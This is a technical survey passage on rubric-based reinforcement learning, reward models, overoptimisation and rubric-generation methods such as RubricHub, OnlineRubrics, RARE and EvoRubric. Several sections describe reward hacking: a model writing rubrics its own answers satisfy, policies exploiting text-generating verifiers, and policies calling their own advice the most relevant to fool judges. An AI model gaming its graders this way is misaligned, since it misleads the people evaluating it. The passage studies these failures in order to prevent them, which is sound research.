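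*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives the clearest reason for such precautions. One model both solves tasks and writes the rubrics that grade the solutions. If the same reward trained both abilities, the model could learn to write rubrics that its own solutions satisfy, which would raise scores without improving the solutions. RLAC avoids this by training its critic and policy on opposing objectives and using a verifier to settle which is right. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* instead has the agent attempt the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and rewards a rubric for ranking verified successes above verified failures. Ordinary runs can then use the rubric without a verifier, but training the model to write rubrics still requires one.

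## Training without checks: reward models and self-distillation

A critic reduces the number of checks, but every sample still needs at least one verdict. Two other methods remove criterion checks from the training loop. A reward model gives each answer one overall score, which it has learned from earlier comparisons between answers. In self-distillation, the policy learns without scores by imitating a copy of itself that can read the rubric. Someone still has to collect the comparisons for the first method or write the rubrics for the second.

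### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label saying which answer is better. The usual assumption, which DPO shares, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

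Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻))

Here a⁺ is the preferred answer and σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same reward, 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

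The reward model scores a new answer in one pass over the prompt and answer, whereas a judge that writes verdicts needs another pass for every token it writes. An update with 2,048 samples takes 2,048 passes with the reward model, while judging each criterion separately takes about 53,000 verdicts if each rubric has 26 criteria.

The main advantage is that labellers don't have to explain their preferences. The earlier rubric gave full marks to a biography of Marie Curie that included a made-up fatal laboratory explosion. A labeller who notices the false claim prefers a biography without it, and that preference helps train the reward model on a criterion nobody wrote down.

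The reward model learns that criterion only if labellers notice such faults and the data contains enough of them. A labeller's choice between two biographies has many possible explanations, since the better one may also be shorter or more neatly formatted. The developer could read a written criterion, but can't look up which explanation the model has learned.

### Too much optimisation

A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those in its training pairs. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and the reward model overrates some of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller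 reward models, called proxies, on the labels. When they optimised policies against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new policy's answers. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed two formulas:

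choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first term is the benefit of optimising, and the second is the damage from the proxy's errors. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising drift from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early.

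*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The problem also appeared in an experiment in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that used an 8-billion-parameter preference model. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, fell 8.1 points between the second and fifth passes through the data. A controller prevented the decline by rebalancing the preference model's dimensions whenever one began to dominate.

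Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move up to a KL divergence of K. With p as the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt,

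gain in true quality ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds log M, increasing K further can't raise the limit. More comparisons raise it, but very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The team tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. Growth proportional to log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth proportional to M explained 57.1%. The team selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, and did not use human preferences in any of the tests.

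### Keeping up with the policy

The standard remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which can take a lot of labelling and compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls retraining at every round computationally prohibitive. It instead feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, so only a small component needs updating. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on groups of answers that the current policy has just written. This update is self-supervised, so the reward model adapts to the new answers without any human judgements of them.

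A model that only outputs a score can still be harder to fool than a judge that generates text. Gupta and Joshi review a study of mathematical verifiers in which simple patterns fooled text-generating verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while score-only verifiers were robust to them. In training, a policy learned to exploit a text-generating verifier but not a score-only one. However, these verifiers compared answers with a known solution, which reward models for open-ended tasks don't have.

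### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They used 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each instruction, after reading answers of varying quality.
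2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction.
3. The 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check the item, its verdict counted too.
4. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the policy with DPO to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

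For comparison, two public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), chose the preferred answers instead. In another version, the 72B model gave overall scores without a checklist.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
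| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench column gives the share of answers that meet every constraint, and the AlpacaEval column adjusts for length. The first three benchmarks test explicit instructions, and checklists did best on all of them, though their lead was clear only on FollowBench. The last two test general quality, and Skywork did best on both, so the paper's title is too broad. This pattern makes sense because a checklist derived from an instruction captures what the user asked for, while general quality also depends on things users leave unsaid. The size of the judge doesn't explain the checklist's success, since the same judge did much worse without a checklist.

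A scorer's accuracy at picking the better of two stored answers again poorly predicted its usefulness in training. On RewardBench, which measures this accuracy, Skywork was right on 89.9% of hard chat examples and the checklist scores on 80.7%.

The policy trained only on answers from its starting point, so the experiment didn't test the reward models' main weakness, which is scoring answers from a policy that has drifted. It does show how much time they save, since grading with checklists took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, about thirty times as long as the training itself. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours but gave less consistent results on FollowBench.

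### Why errors among the best answers matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study which errors in a reward do the most harm. They start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base policy. The ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for a reward of 1.0 is about 148 times the multiplier for 0.5.

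Suppose the true quality of an answer is its rank among the base policy's answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the reward misorders the answers but keeps the same spread of scores. Their theorem then says that the trained policy moves equally far from the base policy whatever the misordering, and that its win rate against the base policy is

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

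where q(u) is the true quality of the answers with reward u. If the order is correct and β = 0.1, the win rate is 90.0%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers it only to 89.8%, but reversing the better half lowers it to 59.5%. A reward can therefore look accurate on average and still fail in training.

The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards. Real reward models can overrate features such as length or a confident tone, and the theorem doesn't cover this error.

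The best answers are hard to collect because the base policy seldom writes them. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn their style instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical prompts with Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy. GPT-4.1 labelled the preferences, wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model.

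| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Reward model, trained on a stronger model's answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Reward model, trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised with four varied pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 35.1% |

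The first reward model beat the unrevised rubric by five points on win rate but matched it on HealthBench. The preference data evidently captured something the rubric had missed, but without a gain on HealthBench, it is less clear whether that was real quality or only GPT-4.1's preferences. The reward models were also trained on at most about 10,000 pairs, while other teams have used up to 20 million.

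The revised rubrics did best. GPT-4.1 revised each rubric by comparing the two highest-scoring answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned.

These revisions helped most on pairs of strong answers, as the theorem predicts. The rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 47.9% on these pairs, compared with 66.2% to 69.8% on weaker pairs. (Ties count as errors, so scores below 50% aren't worse than guessing.) Rubrics revised with four less varied pairs reached 49.2% on strong answers but produced a slightly worse policy, so accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the policy's quality. In longer runs, the revised rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't eliminate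 it.

### Writing as if the rubric were visible

A rubric can also guide a model while it writes. Rezaei and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt of four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without further training, and the models' scores rose by 31 to 46 points. Qwen2.5-7B went from 33 to 78 on medical prompts. The models could already produce much better answers but needed to be given the criteria.

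Users don't supply rubrics, so the aim is to get the same behaviour without them. Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation trains one copy of the base model, the student, and keeps a second copy, the teacher, frozen.

1. The student reads only the prompt and writes one answer.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. At each position in the answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. It writes nothing itself.
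3. The update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

For an answer of n tokens, let Sₜ be the student's probabilities at position t, and let Tₜ be the teacher's. The loss is the average difference between them:

loss = (D(S₁, T₁) + D(S₂, T₂) + … + D(Sₙ, Tₙ)) / n

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with their midpoint M = (S + T)/2:

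D(S, T) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M)

KL(P‖Q) is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all tokens a. The method clips large values so they can't dominate the update.

In the Curie example, the student might finish a sentence and give a 10% probability to "During", which could begin a sentence about the war. The teacher, given the criterion about X-ray units, might give it 30%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, D is 0.03, and the update makes "During" more likely. Every token has its own target here, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one reward.

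For reasoning models, leaving the teachers' reasoning traces out of the loss improved scores by 2 to 4 points. The teachers mentioned the rubric in 70–73% of their medical reasoning traces, often by criterion number, although they were instructed not to. A student that learned from those traces would refer to criteria it had never seen.

### Results without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge. The table gives the average gain in points over the untrained policies.

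| Benchmark | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| HealthBench | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| **Medical average** | **5.9** | **6.1** |
| RubricHub, science | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ResearchQA | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| **Science average** | **4.5** | **4.9** |

The averages are practically equal, but self-distillation used one sample per prompt instead of sixteen and avoided the million or more judge calls that each GRPO run needed. Within the medical average, self-distillation did better on rubrics from the collection it had trained on, while GRPO did better on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. Most results come from single runs, and the team picked each run's best checkpoint by its RubricHub score, which slightly inflates both methods' scores on that benchmark.

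A stronger judge changes the comparison in science. With GPT-OSS-120B supplying the reward, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's RubricHub score to 39.2, compared with 35.9 for self-distillation. In medicine, the two methods scored almost the same, at 36.7 and 36.8. A developer who can afford a strong judge may therefore still prefer GRPO.

Self-distillation reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. In the audit of Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO and to 35.1% with self-distillation. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the figures are approximate, but the difference is large.

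Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), a separate team at Apple, found a bigger advantage for self-distillation in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*. They trained three models on 2,000 HealthBench prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation scored between 20.3% and 21.5%, GRPO 19.3% and the untrained policy 16.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best self-distilled policy scored 21.3% and GRPO only 11.6%, even though GRPO trained with the same GPT-4.1 judge that graded the final answers. The untrained Llama policy scored 14.1%, so GRPO made it worse, and the large margin may reflect a weak GRPO baseline more than a strong method.

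Both teams also tried showing the teacher a reference answer instead of the rubric, but this worked less well. Bablani and colleagues explain that a reference answer is only one of many good answers. A teacher that has seen it gives high probability to its wording, which does little to help a student whose own answer takes a different approach.

### Why most of the gap remains

In medicine, self-distillation recovered about 20% of the gap between answers written with and without the rubric, and in science it recovered 11%. These shares are rough because a different judge measured the gap. They are probably low partly because the student has to guess what the rubric requires. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that when a teacher has information the student lacks, the student can do no better than match the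 teacher's probabilities averaged over everything that information might have been.

Suppose half the rubrics for similar medical questions require a disclaimer. The teacher starts a disclaimer with probability 0.9 if the rubric requires one and 0.1 if not. The student can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns a probability of 0.5 for both. The proof uses KL divergence from teacher to student. The exact optimum differs under the Jensen–Shannon loss, but the student lacks the same information under either loss.

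*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of identical bits, and the student writes random ones. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's string and outputs that bit at every position, so on its own it would always succeed. But the student can't predict that bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over both cases, the teacher's output matches what the student already does, so training changes nothing. Rubrics are more predictable than this, because the prompt largely determines what a good answer should contain.

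In mathematics, where the teacher sees a worked solution, the benefit also shrank as models grew. Hossain and colleagues measured gains of 3.05 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for an 8-billion-parameter one. This pattern hasn't appeared with rubrics so far. Rezaei and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained more than Qwen3-4B on all four benchmarks.

### What the teacher can't supply

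The teacher is only the base model with extra instructions, so it can't demonstrate what the model fails to do even when given the rubric. Qwen2.5-3B still missed 29% of the medical rubric's weight when it could read the criteria. If a model can't keep a biography under 200 words when told to, the student won't learn to do so from its probabilities. GRPO can learn from a rare sample that happens to succeed, provided that the judge marks it as a success. *RISED* (2026), a method for agents, adds a self-distillation loss to the GRPO loss, so it can still learn from such samples, but it again requires a reward for each sample.

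A developer can estimate the potential benefit before training by grading a few hundred answers written with and without the rubric. A small gap in scores means the teacher has little to pass on. A large gap is encouraging, but most of it may not transfer.

Self-distillation also fails to teach qualities the rubric leaves out. If no criterion mentions false claims, the rubric doesn't make the teacher any less likely to tell the story about the laboratory explosion. The harm may be milder than with GRPO, because the teacher still behaves like the base model on qualities the rubric omits, and training doesn't reward the student for sacrificing them. False claims still rose, but by less than with GRPO, which fits this explanation.

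Finally, every training prompt needs a rubric. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) first trains a model to write the rubrics, then shows them to the teacher. Without a judge, rubric quality matters even more, because the rubrics are the only new information that training provides.

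## Generating and revising rubrics automatically

Self-distillation and rubric rewards both need a rubric for every training prompt, and experts write rubrics slowly. Most developers therefore ask a language model to write them. The simplest method uses one call per prompt. Other methods generate many criteria and choose among them, or change the rubric while the policy trains. Most aim to improve coverage, which is how much of what matters in an answer the criteria capture. Better coverage usually requires more grading, because every sample must be judged on each added criterion.

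### RubricHub: three stages before training

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe how they built the collection that several of the experiments above used for training. It has about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Language models write each rubric in three stages:

1. A model reads the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles. The principles require, for example, that each criterion test only one thing and that a judge can verify it. The reference answer keeps the criteria close to what real answers contain.
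2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write candidate rubrics. A further call merges them, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts.
3. A model studies two answers that score highly on the merged rubric and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. A general check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case efficiently.

The third stage resembles the revision that Zhang and colleagues made with pairs of strong answers. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline to measure how much each stage contributed. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical benchmark.

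| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One plain call to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Principles and reference answer added | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Several models' proposals merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The plain call provided 88% of the total gain on HealthBench and 73% on LLMEval-Med. The refinements added 5.3 and 7.8 points, respectively. Replacing the GPT-OSS-120B judge with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the scores by about as much, 5.9 and 7.7 points.

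Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' questions. The new rubrics raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The questions were the same, but newer models wrote the new rubrics, which are probably also much longer. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, while RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30, although the principles set a limit of 25.

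The best policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate GPT-5.1 answers selected from a larger set using the rubrics, so its score isn't due to the rewards alone.

RubricHub covers faults least well. Adding criteria with negative weights lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The RubricHub team attributes the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria, so they used only positive weights. That choice probably contributed to the imbalance towards inclusion criteria that the Scale AI team found.

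RubricHub thus replaces experts' time with a few one-time model calls per prompt and improves coverage of required content, but every sample takes more checking. The team lists the compute and delay of rubric-based training as limitations and says that running judges in parallel solves only part of the problem.

### Finding criteria is easier than choosing among them

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how much of an expert's rubric a model can reproduce. They studied due diligence, the review of documents before a company makes an acquisition or signs a large contract. They took 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a public benchmark of legal work, developed their method on 16 and tested it on the other four. Each test task has 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. One criterion requires the summary to state a total contract value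 of $43.2 million.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generates candidate criteria in five ways. The first is to write freely from the task and documents. The second goes through contracts provision by provision, the third follows each company or person across documents, and the fourth starts from stated facts. The fifth adds missing figures and names back to existing candidates. If a report mentions seven staff retention awards worth $1.85 million but a schedule lists six worth $1.775 million, the model can write a criterion that requires the reviewer to flag the mismatch.

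This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Averaged by type of task, coverage was 87.2%, compared with 78.2% for a single call to the same model. In ablation tests, adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more candidates in the existing ways added at most 1.5.

A rubric of that length is impractical for training, because at the average of 390 criteria, an update with 2,048 samples would take about 800,000 verdicts. The team therefore ranked the candidate criteria. Their ranker converts each candidate into a vector and measures its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, so candidates that resemble many others come first. For comparison, a greedy procedure with access to the expert rubric repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most expert criteria not yet covered.

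| Candidates kept | Coverage with the ranker | Coverage with the expert rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Sixty candidates chosen by a greedy procedure that uses the expert criteria cover as many of those criteria as the whole pool does, but the ranker's top 60 cover only about a third. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which names ranking, not generation, as the limit on rubric construction. The ranker uses a similarity formula, not a language model's judgement, and favours candidates that repeat one another, so it is poorly suited to covering many different requirements. A practical method would not have the expert criteria, so it could hardly match the greedy procedure.

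Karkehabadi and colleagues tried two selectors based on language models. Both lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, by 0.098 compared with keeping every candidate. Discarding the 30% of candidates with the lowest similarity scores raised F1 by 0.066. This suggests that language models also select badly, but the tests don't measure how well a model would choose the best 60.

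The evidence is also thin because it comes from only four test tasks. The same model generated the candidates and decided whether they matched the experts' criteria, and no person checked those decisions. The team also did not train a policy. The method improves coverage, but it needs a better selector to produce rubrics that are practical to check. It also still depends on experts, because the team built it from requirements in the 16 development rubrics.

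### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

Preference data provides one test of whether a rubric is useful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* presents Rubric-ARM, which rewards both a rubric generator and a judge when the judge, using the generated rubric, picks the answer that labellers preferred. *EvoRubric* describes the training as alternating between the generator and the judge.

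Suppose labellers preferred a biography of Marie Curie without an invented laboratory explosion to one that included it. A judge using a rubric that lists only required facts has no basis for the same preference, so the rubric generator can get a higher reward by adding a criterion about accuracy. The labels can therefore add requirements that nobody wrote down, as they do for an ordinary reward model, but a developer can read the criteria in a generated rubric.

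### OnlineRubrics: new criteria from pairs of answers

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every habit that the policy develops. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite policies that learned to describe their own advice as the most relevant, which often fooled the judge. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. For each prompt, one update works as follows:

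1. The policy writes 16 answers. A control policy, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step, supplies eight answers for comparison.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs, each with one answer from the current policy and one from the control. It sees the existing rubric and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric misses. Each new criterion must concern something in one of the two answers.
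3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy. The next update starts again from the original rubric.

In the Curie example, suppose sample A meets all five criteria but also contains the invented explosion, while the control policy's biography says she died of an illness. The language model might add the criterion "makes no false claim about how she died", with a weight of 3. Sample A fails this criterion, and the other three samples pass it.

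| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the original rubric (out of 10) | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Advantage | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0.00 | −1.62 |
| Points with the new criterion (out of 13) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Advantage | +0.29 | +1.06 | +0.29 | −1.64 |

The update now favours B, but it still raises A's probability. If the new criterion had a weight of 5, A's advantage would be −0.29, so whether training reinforces the false claim depends on a weight that a model chose.

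Rezaei and colleagues also derive a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead an update. Let g* be the gradient (the direction in which the update moves the parameters) if the reward included every true criterion, and let g be the gradient with only the written ones. Then

size of (g* − g) ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

S is the root mean square size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The bound holds because each verdict is 0 or 1, so the missing criteria can change a sample's reward by at most their total weight. Adding a true criterion lowers the bound. The proof assumes correct verdicts and doesn't cover false or irrelevant criteria, which can make the gradient worse.

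The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, each with a human-written rubric of about ten criteria. The scores are win rates on two benchmarks of general instructions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| New criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
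| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The largest gain over the fixed rubric is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it falls to 2.4 points after adjustment for length. With the initial model as control, the adjusted gain is 3.5 points. Longer answers therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the improvement. In science, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a small gain for such a noisy benchmark.

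The new criteria can catch faults that experts didn't foresee. For one chemistry prompt, the human rubric has 20 criteria and OnlineRubrics added 13, including a ban on switching languages partway through. But another of the new criteria requires precise and justified details of yields, temperatures and reaction times. Compound criteria like this, when only partly met, were the most common source of undeserved credit in the Scale AI study, so the added criteria may also lead to more verifier errors.

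### RARE: replacing what every sample satisfies

OnlineRubrics gives the judge more criteria to check, whereas RARE keeps the number fixed. RARE replaces criteria on which every sample gets full marks, since these don't affect how GRPO compares the samples. It keeps criteria that every sample fails, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

1. The policy writes eight answers, and a judge scores each one on every criterion, from 0 to that criterion's maximum.
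2. The training code finds the criteria with full marks for all eight answers. GPT-5.4 compares the answers and replaces up to three of these criteria with new ones about remaining differences in quality.
3. The judge scores the same eight answers on the new criteria in one request. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaced.
4. GRPO uses the revised scores for the current update, and the replacements stay in the rubric for later visits to the prompt.

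In the Curie example, the only criterion that all four samples meet is the 200-word limit, worth one point. If the criterion about Curie's death replaces it, A's total drops from 10 points to 9 and the others stay the same. A's advantage falls from +0.97 to +0.79, the same as B's. The correction is weaker than in OnlineRubrics because the new criterion has the same low weight as the old one. The rubric also no longer limits the biography's length.

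*RARE* tests the method on video scripts, using Qwen3-4B as the policy and averaging results over four training runs. GPT-5.4 scores the final scripts on twelve fixed measures, such as whether the plot makes sense.

| Reward | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| RARE, replacements describe good qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
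| RARE, replacements describe flaws to avoid | 75.8 |

The best version gained 3.8 points over the fixed rubric. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the scripts, which could favour RARE, but people also preferred RARE's scripts. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs blind. The majority chose RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13, and the other nine pairs were undecided.

In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the user had requested, so the criterion that checked for this no longer separated them. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script got full marks because its final reveal accounted for the clues. Another got zero because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

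Criteria about flaws separated the samples more often than criteria about good qualities. This seems to conflict with RubricHub's result that penalties made training worse. One likely reason is that RARE derives each flaw from answers the policy has just written. It also gives credit for avoiding the flaw, so the judge doesn't have to apply negative weights.

Revising the rubric during training doesn't help by itself. The team adapted two other methods that do this, and they scored 1.2 and 1.6 points below the corresponding fixed rubrics. The original versions might have done better, since neither was designed for scripts.

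The policy may also stop meeting requirements after they are removed from the rubric. At the end of training, 90.4% of new scripts still met all the replaced criteria that the team rechecked for their prompt, up from 86.6% at the halfway point, so the policy wasn't steadily forgetting the old requirements. But a third of the groups of eight contained at least one script that didn't meet them all, so the old criteria could have distinguished between samples in those groups again. Some of these failures are due to chance, because RARE replaces a criterion after only eight successes, which a policy that sometimes fails the criterion can still achieve. A failure rate of about one in ten may be tolerable for scripts, but it is too high for a requirement such as advising someone to call an ambulance.

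### EvoRubric: rewarding the model that writes the criteria

OnlineRubrics and RARE both use a separate model to write criteria, and neither trains it. In EvoRubric, the policy writes both the answers and the criteria, and it earns rewards for each. For each prompt, it writes eight answers, reads them, and then writes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that are false, redundant or unsupported by the task. GPT-OSS-120B grades the answers on the remaining criteria.

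The reward for a set of criteria has three main parts:

reward = validity + separation + agreement − penalties

Validity is the share of criteria that pass the screen. Separation is the share of passing criteria that distinguish between the eight answers, multiplied by validity. Agreement is the correlation between the answers' scores under this set and their average scores under the other sets, also multiplied by validity, with negative correlations counted as zero. The penalties discourage long or lopsided sets.

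For example, suppose four of a set's five criteria pass the screen, three of those four separate the answers, and the correlation is 0.5. Validity is 0.8, separation is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The reward is 1.8 before penalties. A criterion that every answer meets adds nothing to separation, so the policy can't earn the full reward by writing criteria that its answers already satisfy.

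The method always keeps the original rubric. It stores up to ten additional criteria per prompt and drops each one once every answer satisfies it.

Averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs, Qwen3-8B scored 52.9 with a fixed rubric and 56.3 with EvoRubric. With an untrained generator of the same size, it scored 53.2, so nearly all of the gain depends on training the generator. In medicine, EvoRubric scored 45.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.3 when GPT-4.1 was the untrained generator. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, graded these tests.

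EvoRubric improved answers mainly in concision and relevance. On 50 medical prompts, three annotators preferred its answer in 42% of cases and the answer from the policy with an untrained generator of the same size in 28%. They preferred EvoRubric on concision (54% to 10%) and relevance (58% to 12%), but not on completeness (20% to 28%). The new criteria seem to have made answers more focused, which fixed rubrics often fail to do.

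### Adding criteria on a schedule

Rubric Curriculum RL also changes the rubric during training, but people write the criteria, in one short list for the whole task. The training code adds them one at a time. A frozen copy of the initial policy compares every pair of samples on one criterion. A sample's reward for that criterion is the share of the other samples that it beats.

The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. With three active criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If one of eight samples beats six of the others on the newest criterion and three and five on the earlier ones, its reward is

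½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 5/7 = 0.71

In creative writing, the code adds a criterion every 100 updates. The team chose this interval after training policies on single criteria. In those runs, each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 updates and then declined.

Qwen3-4B trained with the method beat the untrained policy in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark, while the same model trained with a fixed rubric won 57.5%. Most of the difference comes from comparing samples in pairs, since pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached 69.6%. The schedule with ordinary scores reached only 55.7%. Three human annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to the untrained policy's 70.5% of the time, but they didn't compare them with stories from the fixed-rubric policy.

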